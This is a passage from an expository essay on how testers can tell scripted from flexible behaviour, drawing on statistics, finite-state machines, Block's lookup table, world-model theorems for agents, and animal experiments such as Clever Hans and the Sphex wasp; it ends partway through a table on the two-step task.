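Often a tester only wants to know whether the machine's output depends on one thing, such as the patient's number or the day of the week, and doesn't need to identify the whole machine. The evidence for dependence and for independence is then very unequal.

The output is a function *f*(*a*, *c*, *r*), where *a* is the part of the input that the tester changes, *c* is everything else that could affect the output, and *r* is any random choices the program makes. If the tester keeps *c* and *r* fixed, changes *a* to *b*, and sees a different output, that single result proves that the output depends on that part of the input. Independence requires the outputs to match for every pair *a* and *b*, whatever *c* and *r* are, and finitely many matches cannot prove this when there are infinitely many cases. The clinic's tester could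 try 999,999 patient numbers without seeing any difference, and the only untested number, 402517, could still change the output.

A tester can prove independence by testing every possible case. If the assistant had no memory and the number were its only input, a million tests would cover every case. If it has memory, there is no limit to the possible conversations, so the tester again needs an assumption about how many states it has.

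Even proving dependence requires care, because *c* includes the machine's internal state. ELIZA moves on to its next template even when the same sentence is repeated, so someone who typed a sentence about a spoon and then the same sentence about a fork might wrongly conclude that the new word had changed the opening of the reply. The tester has to restart the program before each version.

Testers can also easily misdescribe what they changed. Replacing "Tuesday" with "Thursday" changes the day, but it also makes the message one letter longer. A different reply shows that something about the replacement mattered. To find out whether it was the day, the tester needs further comparisons that change one property without the other.

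### When the outputs are random

When a program chooses its replies at random, the previous argument still applies if the tester can make the program repeat the same random choices. Otherwise, the tester has to compare how often each output occurs.

Suppose an assistant offers a morning appointment in 60 of 100 conversations when the patient signs as "Dr Smith", and in 40 of 100 when the patient signs as "Mr Smith". Each conversation starts afresh, and nothing else differs. If every patient had an even chance of a morning offer regardless of title, a gap of at least 20 offers would still occur in about 6 of 1,000 such comparisons. The result is strong evidence that the title matters, but it isn't proof. A tester who tried 200 irrelevant changes should expect about one gap that large by chance. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with the usual 95% interval running from about 6 to 34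 percentage points.

A result of 52 against 48 would be weak evidence of any effect, because chance alone produces a gap that large in about 6 of 10 comparisons. It would not show that the title is irrelevant either, because even 50 against 50 is consistent with a true difference of up to about 14 percentage points either way. Narrowing that range to one point either way would take roughly 19,000 conversations with each title, and a smaller difference could still exist.

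A related calculation applies when a tester looks for a rare failure and never sees it. Let *r* be the probability of failure in each test. If the tests are independent, the probability of no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which equals 0.05 when *r* is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 0.03%. If the real rate were 0.03%, only about 1 in 20 series of 10,000 tests would have no failures.

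Even with a failure rate of at most 0.03%, a service that holds a million conversations a month could still fail in 300 of them. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

The rule of three also limits the fault rate in actual use only if the tests resemble that use. For the tester who tried 10,000 random patient numbers, a limit of 0.03% means that up to about 300 of the million possible numbers might trigger the cancellations. If the clinic has issued only 100,000 numbers, all 300 triggers are among them, and patients are equally likely to use the service, they would meet the fault at a rate of 0.3%, ten times the limit. A person looking for trouble would not choose numbers at random, and anyone who knows a trigger can cause the fault every time.

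### Machines that no test can tell apart

Some machines would be indistinguishable even to a tester who knew their outputs for every possible input sequence. Lee and Yannakakis call two machines equivalent if every state in each machine has a counterpart in the other that produces the same outputs for every input sequence.

It is easy to build an equivalent turnstile with a different interior. The new one has two unlocked states instead of one, and each extra coin switches it between them. In either unlocked state, a push lets one person through and locks the bar. The new turnstile has three states and the old one has two, but no sequence of coins and pushes could reveal this.

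Mathur (2006), in *Test Generation from Finite State Models*, calls a machine minimal if no equivalent machine has fewer states. The two-state turnstile is minimal, and merging the two unlocked states of the three-state version produces it. Lee and Yannakakis note that such merging always produces the same machine, apart from the names of the states. Knowing all the outputs would therefore determine the minimal machine, but not whether the real one contains duplicate states.

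It also would not determine how the real machine produces its outputs. A metal latch could operate the turnstile, and so could a chip that looks up the next state in a four-entry table. A computer could also do it by storing a list of every coin and every push, and searching the list each time to work out whether anyone had paid since the last person went through. The latch and the chip store a single fact, while the computer reconstructs that fact from the whole history, but all three have the same minimal machine.

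## Do limited size or broad competence rule out a stored script?

A tester who knows a program's size can sometimes rule out a table that stores every answer separately, because the table would be too large to fit. Moore's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the tester knows the program's size as well as its outputs. An agent that reaches many varied goals must make choices that fit how its surroundings behave, so a tester can use those choices to infer how the surroundings behave. Neither limited size nor broad competence rules out a script built from rules and small tables.

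### A table of every sensible conversation

Block's argument uses a machine that replies from a store of prewritten conversations. The store starts from the finite set of all strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out the strings in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep that party's personality consistent, the team might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

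A more compact version arranges the conversations as a tree, with one stored reply for each series of remarks the judge could make. If the judge has only 10,000 possible remarks at each turn, a very low figure for English, the tree needs about 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, replies to last five turns. At 100 bytes each, these replies would fill ten billion one-terabyte disks. If the team instead listed every conversation separately, with ten sensible replies at each turn, it would need about 10²⁵ conversations. A tree that lasts 20 turns needs 10⁸⁰ replies, which is about the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

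Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a machine of this kind in 1956, as an objection to Turing's test, in the preface to the volume in which Moore published his theorem. The machine's size does not weaken the objection, because neither they nor Block claimed that anyone could build it. Block needed only a coherent example of sensible replies without intelligence. He compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies that somebody else thought up. Unlike the person at the other end of the radio, the machine's programmers did all their thinking before the judge asked anything.

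The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because its linguistic behaviour is deficient, not because of its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism.

A judge could look for such a fault by asking the machine about the latest news. Block answered that an intelligent person can be ignorant of the news, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard none for 25 years. A question about the judge's room is harder to handle, because a machine that receives only typed sentences cannot base its replies on what is in the room. Block therefore extended the table to a robot. He argued that an intelligent being could have eyes that deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of picture sequences could then occur in a given time, and programmers could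 in principle store a response to each.

If that is right, the robot would behave as an intelligent person would in every situation, and a critic would struggle to find fault with its behaviour. The objection therefore looks stronger against the typing machine than against the robot. The robot also needs a far larger table, because a single picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

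### How many answers rule out a table

Tables of this size cannot exist, and a smaller program cannot be one. Testers can make this precise for any program whose length they know. Suppose the program is one million bits long and has answered *k* different questions correctly. If it is a table that stores each question with its answer, it has *m* = 2*k* entries. Assume for now that all the entries differ.

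The program may save space by storing a short code in place of each entry, as long as it can tell where one code ends and the next begins. Such codes cannot all be short. A code of *l* bits uses up a fraction 2^(−*l*) of the available supply, so the lengths must satisfy

Σ 2^(−*lᵢ*) ≤ 1.

The total length is smallest when all the codes are equally long, at log₂ *m* bits each. The table therefore needs at least

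*m* log₂ *m* bits.

With 31,500 questions and 31,500 answers, *m* is 63,000. Each code takes almost 16 bits, so the whole table needs about 1,004,000 bits. That is too large for a million-bit program, so 31,500 correct answers are enough to show that the program is not a table of this kind. A program that works out its answers does not have to grow with the number of tests. For example, the rule "add one to the number" is the same length whether it is tested ten times or ten billion times.

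If some entries repeat, the program can give the common ones shorter codes. An entry that appears *nᵢ* times should get a code of log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) bits, and the minimum total becomes Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*). Both formulas make the table look smaller than it would be, because they leave out the part of the program that searches the entries and expands the codes.

The answers have to be correct, or at least specific to the question. Otherwise, a table that prints the same error message for every question it doesn't contain would seem to have answered them all. Even when the record of answers rules out a table, the program may compute a different function from the one the tester has in mind, as long as the two agree on every question asked so far.

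The calculation is little practical help for a large language model. A trillion weights of 16 bits each hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, enough for a table of about 2 × 10¹¹ questions and answers. A tester sending 1,000 questions a second would need more than six years to exceed that number. The tester would also need to know the model's size, which black-box access does not reveal, and to count anything else the system can consult, such as a database or a search engine.

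### Tables that escape the bound

The calculation assumes that the table stores its questions, but some tables do not need to. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers questions of the form "Has patient 402517 had a flu vaccination?" for every six-digit number. It can store one million bits in a row, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and read the bit at position 402517. If half the answers are yes, the formula gives about 23 million bits for a table that stores all the patient numbers. This table leaves them out and fits into one million bits, yet it is still entirely a stored script. The saving is smaller when the answers all differ, because the table must still store every answer and so needs roughly half the space.

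A size limit is even less useful for ruling out programs that combine a rule with a small table. To give a clinic's opening hours on any date, a program can count the days from a fixed Monday, divide by seven, and use the remainder to pick one of seven stored replies. Apart from holidays, it is right for every date, so no number of correct answers would show that it is too small to produce them. Someone wrote all seven replies in advance, but the program calculates which day of the week the patient is asking about.

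A tester can still count the different replies. A program that only returns whole stored replies must have stored every one the tester has seen. ELIZA avoids that limit by putting the patient's words into its templates.

### What a program for long addition must contain

Hector Levesque challenged John Searle's argument that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009), Levesque replaced the Chinese conversation with a task that is easier to analyse, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. There are 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of numbers, so no book could store the answer to each. A book that fits into the universe must contain some method for working out the sums, and Levesque argued that a person who had learned such a book would have learned to add.

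This argument is persuasive about the complete table, but a method can itself be mostly a table. The usual way of adding two numbers is an example. To add 47 and 85, a pupil adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 4, 8 and the carried 1 to get 13. The pupil needs to know only what to write and what to carry for each pair of digits, with and without a carry from the previous column. That makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, which, together with the rule of moving one column to the left, replace a table of 10²⁰ sums. A machine that adds this way has two internal states, "carry" and "no carry", so it is an even simpler finite-state machine than the clinic's.

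A compact method can also be wrong. Suppose a program adds two ten-digit numbers but decides whether to carry into a column by looking only at the five columns to its right. It makes a mistake only when the digits in each of those five columns add up to nine and there is a carry from further right. This happens in about 1 in 44,000 random sums, if the numbers may begin with zeros, so the program would get 31,500 random sums right in a row about half the time. A record that long is enough to rule out a million-bit table, but it could easily come from a program that does not add correctly.

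### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Broad competence seems to demand more than a shortcut of this kind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals, each a series of steps such as "reach this state, then take that action". If an agent does well enough at such goals, a tester can use its choices to recover an approximate world model, which gives the probability *P* that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, for every *s*, *a* and *s′*.

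Suppose an agent at the clinic can send a text message to a patient with an unconfirmed appointment, and each text has a 0.7 chance of producing a confirmation. After every text the agent can open the file of another patient whose appointment is unconfirmed. The tester does not know the 0.7. To find it, the tester gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- press the left key, then send ten texts and get at most *k* confirmations
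- press the right key, then send ten texts and get more than *k* confirmations

The agent must commit to an alternative with its first key press. A perfect agent chooses the one more likely to succeed. The tester repeats the question with *k* from 0 to 10.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* confirmations | Chance of more than *k* | Best key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
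| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The agent switches keys at *k* = 7, so the tester divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7. The tester needs only the first key press from each question and never has to watch a text being sent.

The theorem allows for mistakes with a failure rate δ. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.4, the agent may still press the right key at *k* = 7, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. It must press the left key at *k* = 8, so the tester's estimate is 0.7 or 0.8.

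The number of steps in the longest series that a goal contains is its depth, *n*. Ten texts make a depth of 21, one step for the key press and two for each text. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the clinic's agent with δ = 0.4, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.19. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require a depth of about 7,000, or 3,500 texts. The guaranteed limit falls as the agent makes fewer mistakes or handles deeper goals, and even a very unreliable agent reveals accurate probabilities if its goals are deep enough.

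### Which agents the theorem covers

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and must not choose its actions at random. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's internal workings or training.

The result by Richens and colleagues does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. If the goal is to get a confirmation with the next action, the agent only has to know whether a text or a phone call is more likely to succeed. It would call if the chance of success were 0.9 with a call and 0.7 with a text, but also if the chances were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the value of any single probability.

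The theorem is also of little use for rare events. Suppose one text in a thousand triggers a fault, and the tester puts the either-or questions to a perfect agent with 500 texts in each goal. The chance that 500 texts trigger no fault is about 0.61, so the agent always prefers "at most *k* faults", even when *k* is 0. It would give the same answers if the fault never occurred. The theorem's error bound is about 0.0014, which is larger than the fault's probability of 0.001.

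Requiring an agent to meet a fixed standard on every goal is strict, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet this requirement. They trained the agents on recorded sequences of random actions in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. A simplified version of the querying method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the goal depth *n* that the agents could handle increased. The result is encouraging, but a 20-state environment is much simpler than a hospital or the internet.

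### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if δ is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for each either-or question always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet the tester learns nothing from its choices. Below the limit, the agent must favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough, so the tester looks for the point where the agent starts to favour the other alternative.

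Cifuentes also found simpler questions, which ask whether the agent would rather aim for an unbroken series of successes or of failures. By contrast, the goal "at most *k* of ten" covers many orders of success and failure, and its written form grows very quickly with the number of attempts. Suppose a text produces a confirmation with probability 0.3. A perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.24). These two choices show that the unknown probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer series, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

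Cifuentes's extension to partly hidden surroundings is less convincing as a claim about what an agent knows. The theorem still holds if the agent cannot see the state at all, but the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. The goals in the proof also carry no penalty for taking a long time, so after its first choice the agent can do no better than move at random. Cifuentes points out both oddities himself. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent might not need the probabilities.

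In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) instead has the agent bet on what it will observe. A bet on whether something will happen shows only whether the agent puts the probability above or below one half, since it bets the same way at 0.6 and at 0.9. The tester learns more by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the bet to a lottery with a 0.7 chance of winning but not to one with a 0.8 chance, it puts the probability between 0.7 and 0.8.

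Nayebi also replaces the fixed standard for every goal with an average over a chosen set of goals. This is much closer to what anyone can measure, since a tester can estimate the average from a sample. But greater depth no longer removes all the error. His error bound never falls below the agent's average shortfall, because an agent with a good average may still do very badly on the questions about a few particular steps.

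Another of his theorems concerns two kinds of conversation that end with the same message but call for opposite predictions, each with high confidence. An agent that does well at both must store something that tells them apart. At the clinic, "Yes, please" may follow an offer of Tuesday or an offer of Thursday, and only the earlier messages show which booking should appear in the calendar. Among the clinic's five programs, doing well in both cases rules out the lookup table, which uses only the current message, but not the finite-state machine, which needs only two states to keep the offers apart.

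Agents are rarely equally good at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) assumes competence only at the goals that depend on one particular step, rather than at all goals. If an agent handles text messages well and home visits badly, its behaviour can then reveal the probabilities for texts, but we can't conclude anything about visits. This assumption fits real systems better, but it no longer supports the original theorem's striking conclusion about a whole world model.

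### Must an agent use what its choices reveal?

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must have a world model. Their theorem supports this only if "having" a world model means that a tester can recover one from the agent's choices. They acknowledge that the proof does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan.

With a stored table, the clinic's agent needs eleven entries to answer the eleven questions about texts: "right" for *k* from 0 to 6 and "left" for *k* from 7 to 10. Anyone can find the 0.7 by looking at where the entries change, but the program never calculates with it or stores it as a number.

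The same approach works for all 20 states and 5 actions in the experiment, which give 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible steps. With ten attempts at each step and eleven values of *k*, the agent needs 22,000 stored choices of one bit each. To carry out those choices, it also needs 400 entries with directions from any state to any other. The whole script fits into less than three kilobytes. It would achieve every goal the method tests perfectly, and a tester could recover the complete world model from it.

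That script works only for a small, known set of questions. The theorem, as stated, requires competence at all goals up to a certain depth *n*, so the system's size matters again. Cifuentes counts on the order of 2^(2*n* × states × actions) goals with just two alternatives. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a depth of ten gives 2²⁰⁰⁰ such goals, or about 10⁶⁰², which is too many for any program to store a separate choice for each.

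An agent competent at all these goals would therefore have to make its choices by some more compact method, such as planning with a world model or following rules that usually lead to the same choices. No tester could fully confirm this competence, since that would mean checking 10⁶⁰² goals.

The theorem does rule out a routine that is insensitive to how its surroundings work, which is what many people mean by a mere script. According to the good regulator theorem of 1970, any good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that even a controller that always does the same thing counts as a model under that older theorem. Their own theorem avoids this weakness, because an agent that pressed the left key at every value of *k* would fail at many of the goals.

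An agent may also have an accurate world model that its choices don't reveal. If it plans badly with that model, its choices will be poor, and the querying method could fail to recover the model. Researchers might still find it in the network's activations.

A change in the surroundings would help to tell the stored table from a system that estimates probabilities. If patients begin to ignore texts and the 0.7 drops to 0.3, the table keeps switching keys at seven until somebody rewrites it, while a system that tracks confirmations will eventually start to switch at three. The theorem doesn't capture this difference because it assumes that the probabilities stay the same. A system with a world model could also fail to adapt if its developers had frozen that model.

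### Predicting what an agent will do in new surroundings

Even a tester who knows that an agent uses a world model may be unable to predict its behaviour after such a change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt assumed that a world model guides the agent and derived bounds on how it could behave in surroundings where nobody has observed it. In general, observed behaviour rules out some possibilities but leaves more than one.

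Different beliefs about causes can lead to the same behaviour until something changes. Suppose patients who tick a box to receive reminders miss fewer appointments, and the clinic's agent double-books the slots of patients who have not ticked it. The agent may believe that reminders bring people in, or that punctual people tick the box. Either belief leads to the same bookings. If the clinic then ticks the box for everybody, an agent with the first belief will stop double-booking, whereas an agent with the second will no longer have any way to tell who is punctual.

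A tester can recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes from an agent's choices. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of these probabilities does not determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half of all patients respond to a text and half respond to a phone call. These may be the same patients, or each patient may respond to only one of the two. The probabilities for a first text and a first call are the same either way, but a patient who has ignored a text will certainly ignore a call in the first case and certainly respond to it in the second.

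### Where the entries came from

The entries in the three-kilobyte script switch from right to left at exactly the correct places, which would be extremely unlikely if nothing had ever worked out or measured the probabilities. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematics of agents, asked whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. A giant table could behave like an agent without being built like one, but he pointed out that an agent may have computed its entries. He therefore conjectured that agent-like behaviour points to an agent-like structure, either in the system itself or in the process that produced it.

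Block's machine fits this conjecture well, since people wrote all of Aunt Bertha's replies. The conjecture also agrees with his complaint that the machine only echoes its programmers' intelligence. But a tester who accepts the conjecture still does not know whether the structure is in the system being tested or in its history.

The strength of the conjecture also depends on what counts as an agent. A program could fill in the 22,000 choices at random, then repeatedly change some and keep the changes that led to more successes. The finished table would look just like one that somebody had calculated. This trial and error responds to the surroundings but needs no model of them and no plan. If it counts as an agent, the conjecture is easier to defend, but a tester can infer less from it about what produced the table.

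## Which experiments have separated scripts from flexible behaviour in animals and people?

The most informative experiments put an animal or a person in a situation where a script would produce different behaviour from other plausible mechanisms. Experimenters can't test a goose as completely as engineers can test a turnstile, because nobody knows a useful upper limit on the number of states in a goose's brain. Instead, they name a few mechanisms that could explain what they have seen, predict what each would do in a new situation, and then create that situation.

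### Finding where the rivals disagree

Suppose mechanism *M₁* would produce result *o* with probability *P*(*o* | *M₁*), and mechanism *M₂* would produce it with probability *P*(*o* | *M₂*). Observing *o* multiplies the odds of *M₁* against *M₂* by

*P*(*o* | *M₁*) / *P*(*o* | *M₂*).

If both mechanisms predict the same behaviour, the ratio is 1 and the experimenter learns nothing, however often they repeat the test. The Tuesday conversation has a ratio of 1 for any two of the clinic's five booking assistants, but "Any day except Tuesday" divides them into three groups.

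The ratio compares only the mechanisms included in it. A result cannot rule out a mechanism that nobody has thought of if that mechanism would have produced the same result. This applies to tests on both language models and animals.

### A goose without her egg

A greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches her neck over it and rolls it back with her bill, making small sideways movements to keep it on course. In a 1938 study, the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen took the egg away while a goose was rolling it. The goose should stop if the egg guides the whole movement, but carry on exactly as before if she is running through a stored sequence.

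By the usual account, the goose kept pulling her empty bill towards the nest but stopped making sideways corrections. A single act therefore had both a scripted part, which ran to its end once triggered, and a responsive part, which depended on the egg.

A textbook exercise from Macmillan gives a different account, in which the side-to-side movement continues all the way to the nest without the egg. That would make the whole act a script. The title of the 1938 paper, as listed in the University of Vienna's *Publications by Konrad Lorenz*, fits the two-part account better. It begins *Taxis und Instinkthandlung*, which refers to a movement steered by a stimulus (taxis) and an instinctive action (*Instinkthandlung*).

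Interrupting the goose gives better evidence of a script than just watching geese does. According to Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1958), Lorenz used the term "fixed patterns" because all members of a species or family make certain movements in the same way, which suggested that they inherit the timing of the muscle actions. But geese that adjusted their movements to the egg might also look alike if their eggs rolled in similar ways.

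Even the pull may not be a stored sequence. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, simulates the goose with a control system, which acts to reduce the difference between what it senses and a target. The simulated movement also continues when the thing the system controls suddenly disappears. Similarly, a thermostat whose broken sensor always reads "cold" keeps heating a warm house, although nobody stored a heating sequence in it. Taking the egg away rules out a goose that stops pulling when she no longer senses the egg, but it doesn't rule out a controller that has lost its signal. Pushing the bill back halfway through the pull might distinguish a stored sequence from a controller. A stored sequence would end short of the nest, whereas a controller that still sensed the bill's position would make up the distance.

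### The wasps that stopped repeating themselves

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he did this forty times to one wasp and she never changed her routine. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years.

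Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the popular version leaves out the wasps that stopped repeating themselves. Fabre himself had met some in a second colony of the same species, where the first wasp he tested dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts, and her neighbours did the same sooner or later. A popular science book of 1931 described Fabre's forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, a wasp studied by the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham that broke the routine. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge retold Fabre's observation without naming him or mentioning the Peckhams' wasp, and cognitive scientists took the story from Wooldridge.

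Keijzer also collected later tests, some of them on the related genus *Ammophila*, which hunts caterpillars.

| Experimenter | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre | one *Sphex* in his first colony | 40 repetitions, until he gave up |
| The Peckhams | one American *Sphex* | dragged the prey in after 4, 4 and 7 repetitions on three different days |
| Baerends | *Ammophila adriaansei* | up to 20 repetitions |
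| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | no more than 3 or 4 repetitions |
| Brockmann | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times; 10 dragged the prey in earlier |

Five of Brockmann's other nine wasps gave up looking for the prey, and the remaining four did not finish for other reasons. Her twelve persistent wasps show that the popular story isn't entirely false, but fifteen moves cannot show that a wasp would have continued for ever.

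A wasp could break the routine without insight. If each fruitless visit made the next one slightly less likely, she would eventually stop repeating it, and that needs only a counter. The Peckhams' wasp needed more repetitions on the last day than on the first, which would be unexpected if she had worked out the trick.

The repetition may also be useful. Brockmann thought it almost certainly was, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, and have to learn a new way of turning if they skip it. An observer who assumes that the visit is only an inspection may therefore mistake a necessary movement for a stupid repetition.

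Baerends's wasps were among the more repetitive, yet they also gave some of the best evidence of flexibility. A female looks after several nests and visits each one without prey before she stocks it. Baerends and his wife used plaster nests so that they could change the number of caterpillars she found. The number she brought afterwards depended on what she had found, and the effect of one visit lasted into the next day. So a wasp that repeats one step twenty times can still remember the state of several nests, and we can infer little about the rest of an animal's behaviour from seeing it get stuck in one routine.

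Keijzer suggests that the wasp story has survived partly because people stop seeing something as an agent once they can control it completely. If he is right, this is the ELIZA effect in reverse, because readers dismiss an animal after hearing about one bad routine.

### What Clever Hans was watching

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, tapped out different answers to different questions with his hoof, so nobody thought he was repeating a fixed sequence. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that he could read, count and do arithmetic. The dispute in 1904 was about what his answers depended on, and whether he worked them out from the question or picked them up from the person asking.

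In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes separating these two explanations by asking the horse the same kinds of question with and without a questioner who knew the answer. In the reading test, for instance, he held up numeral cards so that only the horse could see them. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. They then told each other the numbers and repeated each sum.

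| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the numeral on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a named word among several placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

People in the room could easily give away the answer by accident. When Pfungst asked the horse Hans for the weekdays of 14 dates, Hans got four right. His keeper was present and happened to know the weekdays of exactly those four dates.

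These results showed that Hans needed help, but they did not show how he received it. Von Osten thought the horse's hearing was sharp enough to pick up a question spoken only inwardly. Pfungst put large blinders on Hans and had the questioner stand either in view or out of view. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 tests when he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of 35 when he could not. In another 11 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Discomfort from the blinders could not explain the failures, because Hans also wore them in the tests where he did well.

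Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without noticing, and Hans stopped about 0.3 seconds later. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals deliberately. He asked Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the 20th tap, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and did not move until the 14th tap, Hans tapped 14.

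The timing of the signal also explained behaviour that had looked like thought. If the questioner's head moved after Hans had begun to lower his foot for another tap, he pulled it back before it touched the ground. To spectators, he seemed to have caught himself about to make a mistake.

Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count at all. The tests with questioners who did not know the answer do not quite establish this. Those questioners still straightened up at some point, so a horse that could count but trusted people more than himself would also have stopped at the wrong number. The tests with blinders make this explanation much less likely, because Hans still failed without the misleading signal. They do not rule it out completely, because he spent those tests straining to see the questioner.

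Hans did not follow a fixed script. He responded to cues in his surroundings that were too subtle for human observers to notice. Pfungst's tests ruled out reading and arithmetic as explanations of his success. The remaining explanation was a simple rule that worked only when someone else knew the answer.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

A rat may press a lever for food out of habit, because pressing has been rewarded in the past, or because it expects a particular kind of food and wants it. In either case, it presses while the food is good. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished the two by making the food unattractive, a procedure known as outcome devaluation.

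*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the general design with two levers. A rat learns that the left lever produces, say, cherry-flavoured pellets and the right lever produces grape-flavoured ones. The experimenter then pairs the cherry pellets with illness while the rat is away from the levers. Finally, the rat gets the levers back, but neither produces food.

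The two mechanisms store different things. A habit keeps a single value for each lever, *Q*, and updates it only after a press:

*Q*(left) ← *Q*(left) + *α*(*r* − *Q*(left)),

where *r* is the reward that followed and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Researchers call this kind of learning model-free. In a model-based rat, the value comes from what the lever leads to:

value(left) = *P*(cherry | left) × *V*(cherry).

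Suppose each lever always produces its pellet, and both flavours start with a value of 1. Illness reduces *V*(cherry) to 0. The model-based rat values the left lever at 0 and the right lever at 1, so it prefers the right. The habitual rat still values both levers at 1, because it fell ill without pressing either lever.

The test must withhold the food, because if cherry pellets still arrived, the habitual rat would soon learn from the unpleasant result and both rats would avoid the left lever. The second lever matters too, because a rat that has been ill may press less in general, and only a preference between the levers shows that it has connected the illness with one of them.

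According to Akam and colleagues' summary of such experiments, animals at first prefer the lever whose food they still like, but after long training they may press both equally, depending on the training conditions. Many researchers interpret this change as a shift from model-based control to habit. The lever press looks the same throughout, but a result from an animal's first week may not hold a month later.

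Passing the test requires very little planning. A rat only has to learn that the left lever delivers cherry and that cherry is bad, then combine the two facts. Passing rules out a habit that stores only the value of each lever, but it does not show that the rat could plan a route through a maze or predict more than one step ahead.

### A task that seemed to reveal planning

Outcome devaluation tests an animal's choice after a single change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the two-step task so that the value of outcomes would keep changing and every trial would give some evidence. The task has since become very popular.

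Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On every trial, they chose between two symbols, here called A and B. Symbol A led to one coloured screen, say red, 70% of the time and to another, say blue, 30% of the time. Symbol B had the reverse probabilities. Each screen offered a second choice between two options, and each option paid money with its own probability. These four probabilities drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so people had to keep learning.

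The trials that matter most are those on which a symbol leads to the less usual screen. Suppose that both screens start with a value of 0.5, and someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner simply raises the value of A, because choosing A led to a win. A planner raises the value of the blue screen, say to 0.75, and then works out what each symbol is worth:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575
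- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B because B is the better way to reach blue. The two mechanisms lead to different choices only after a rare transition.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| usual screen, win | repeat | repeat |
| usual screen, no win | switch | switch |
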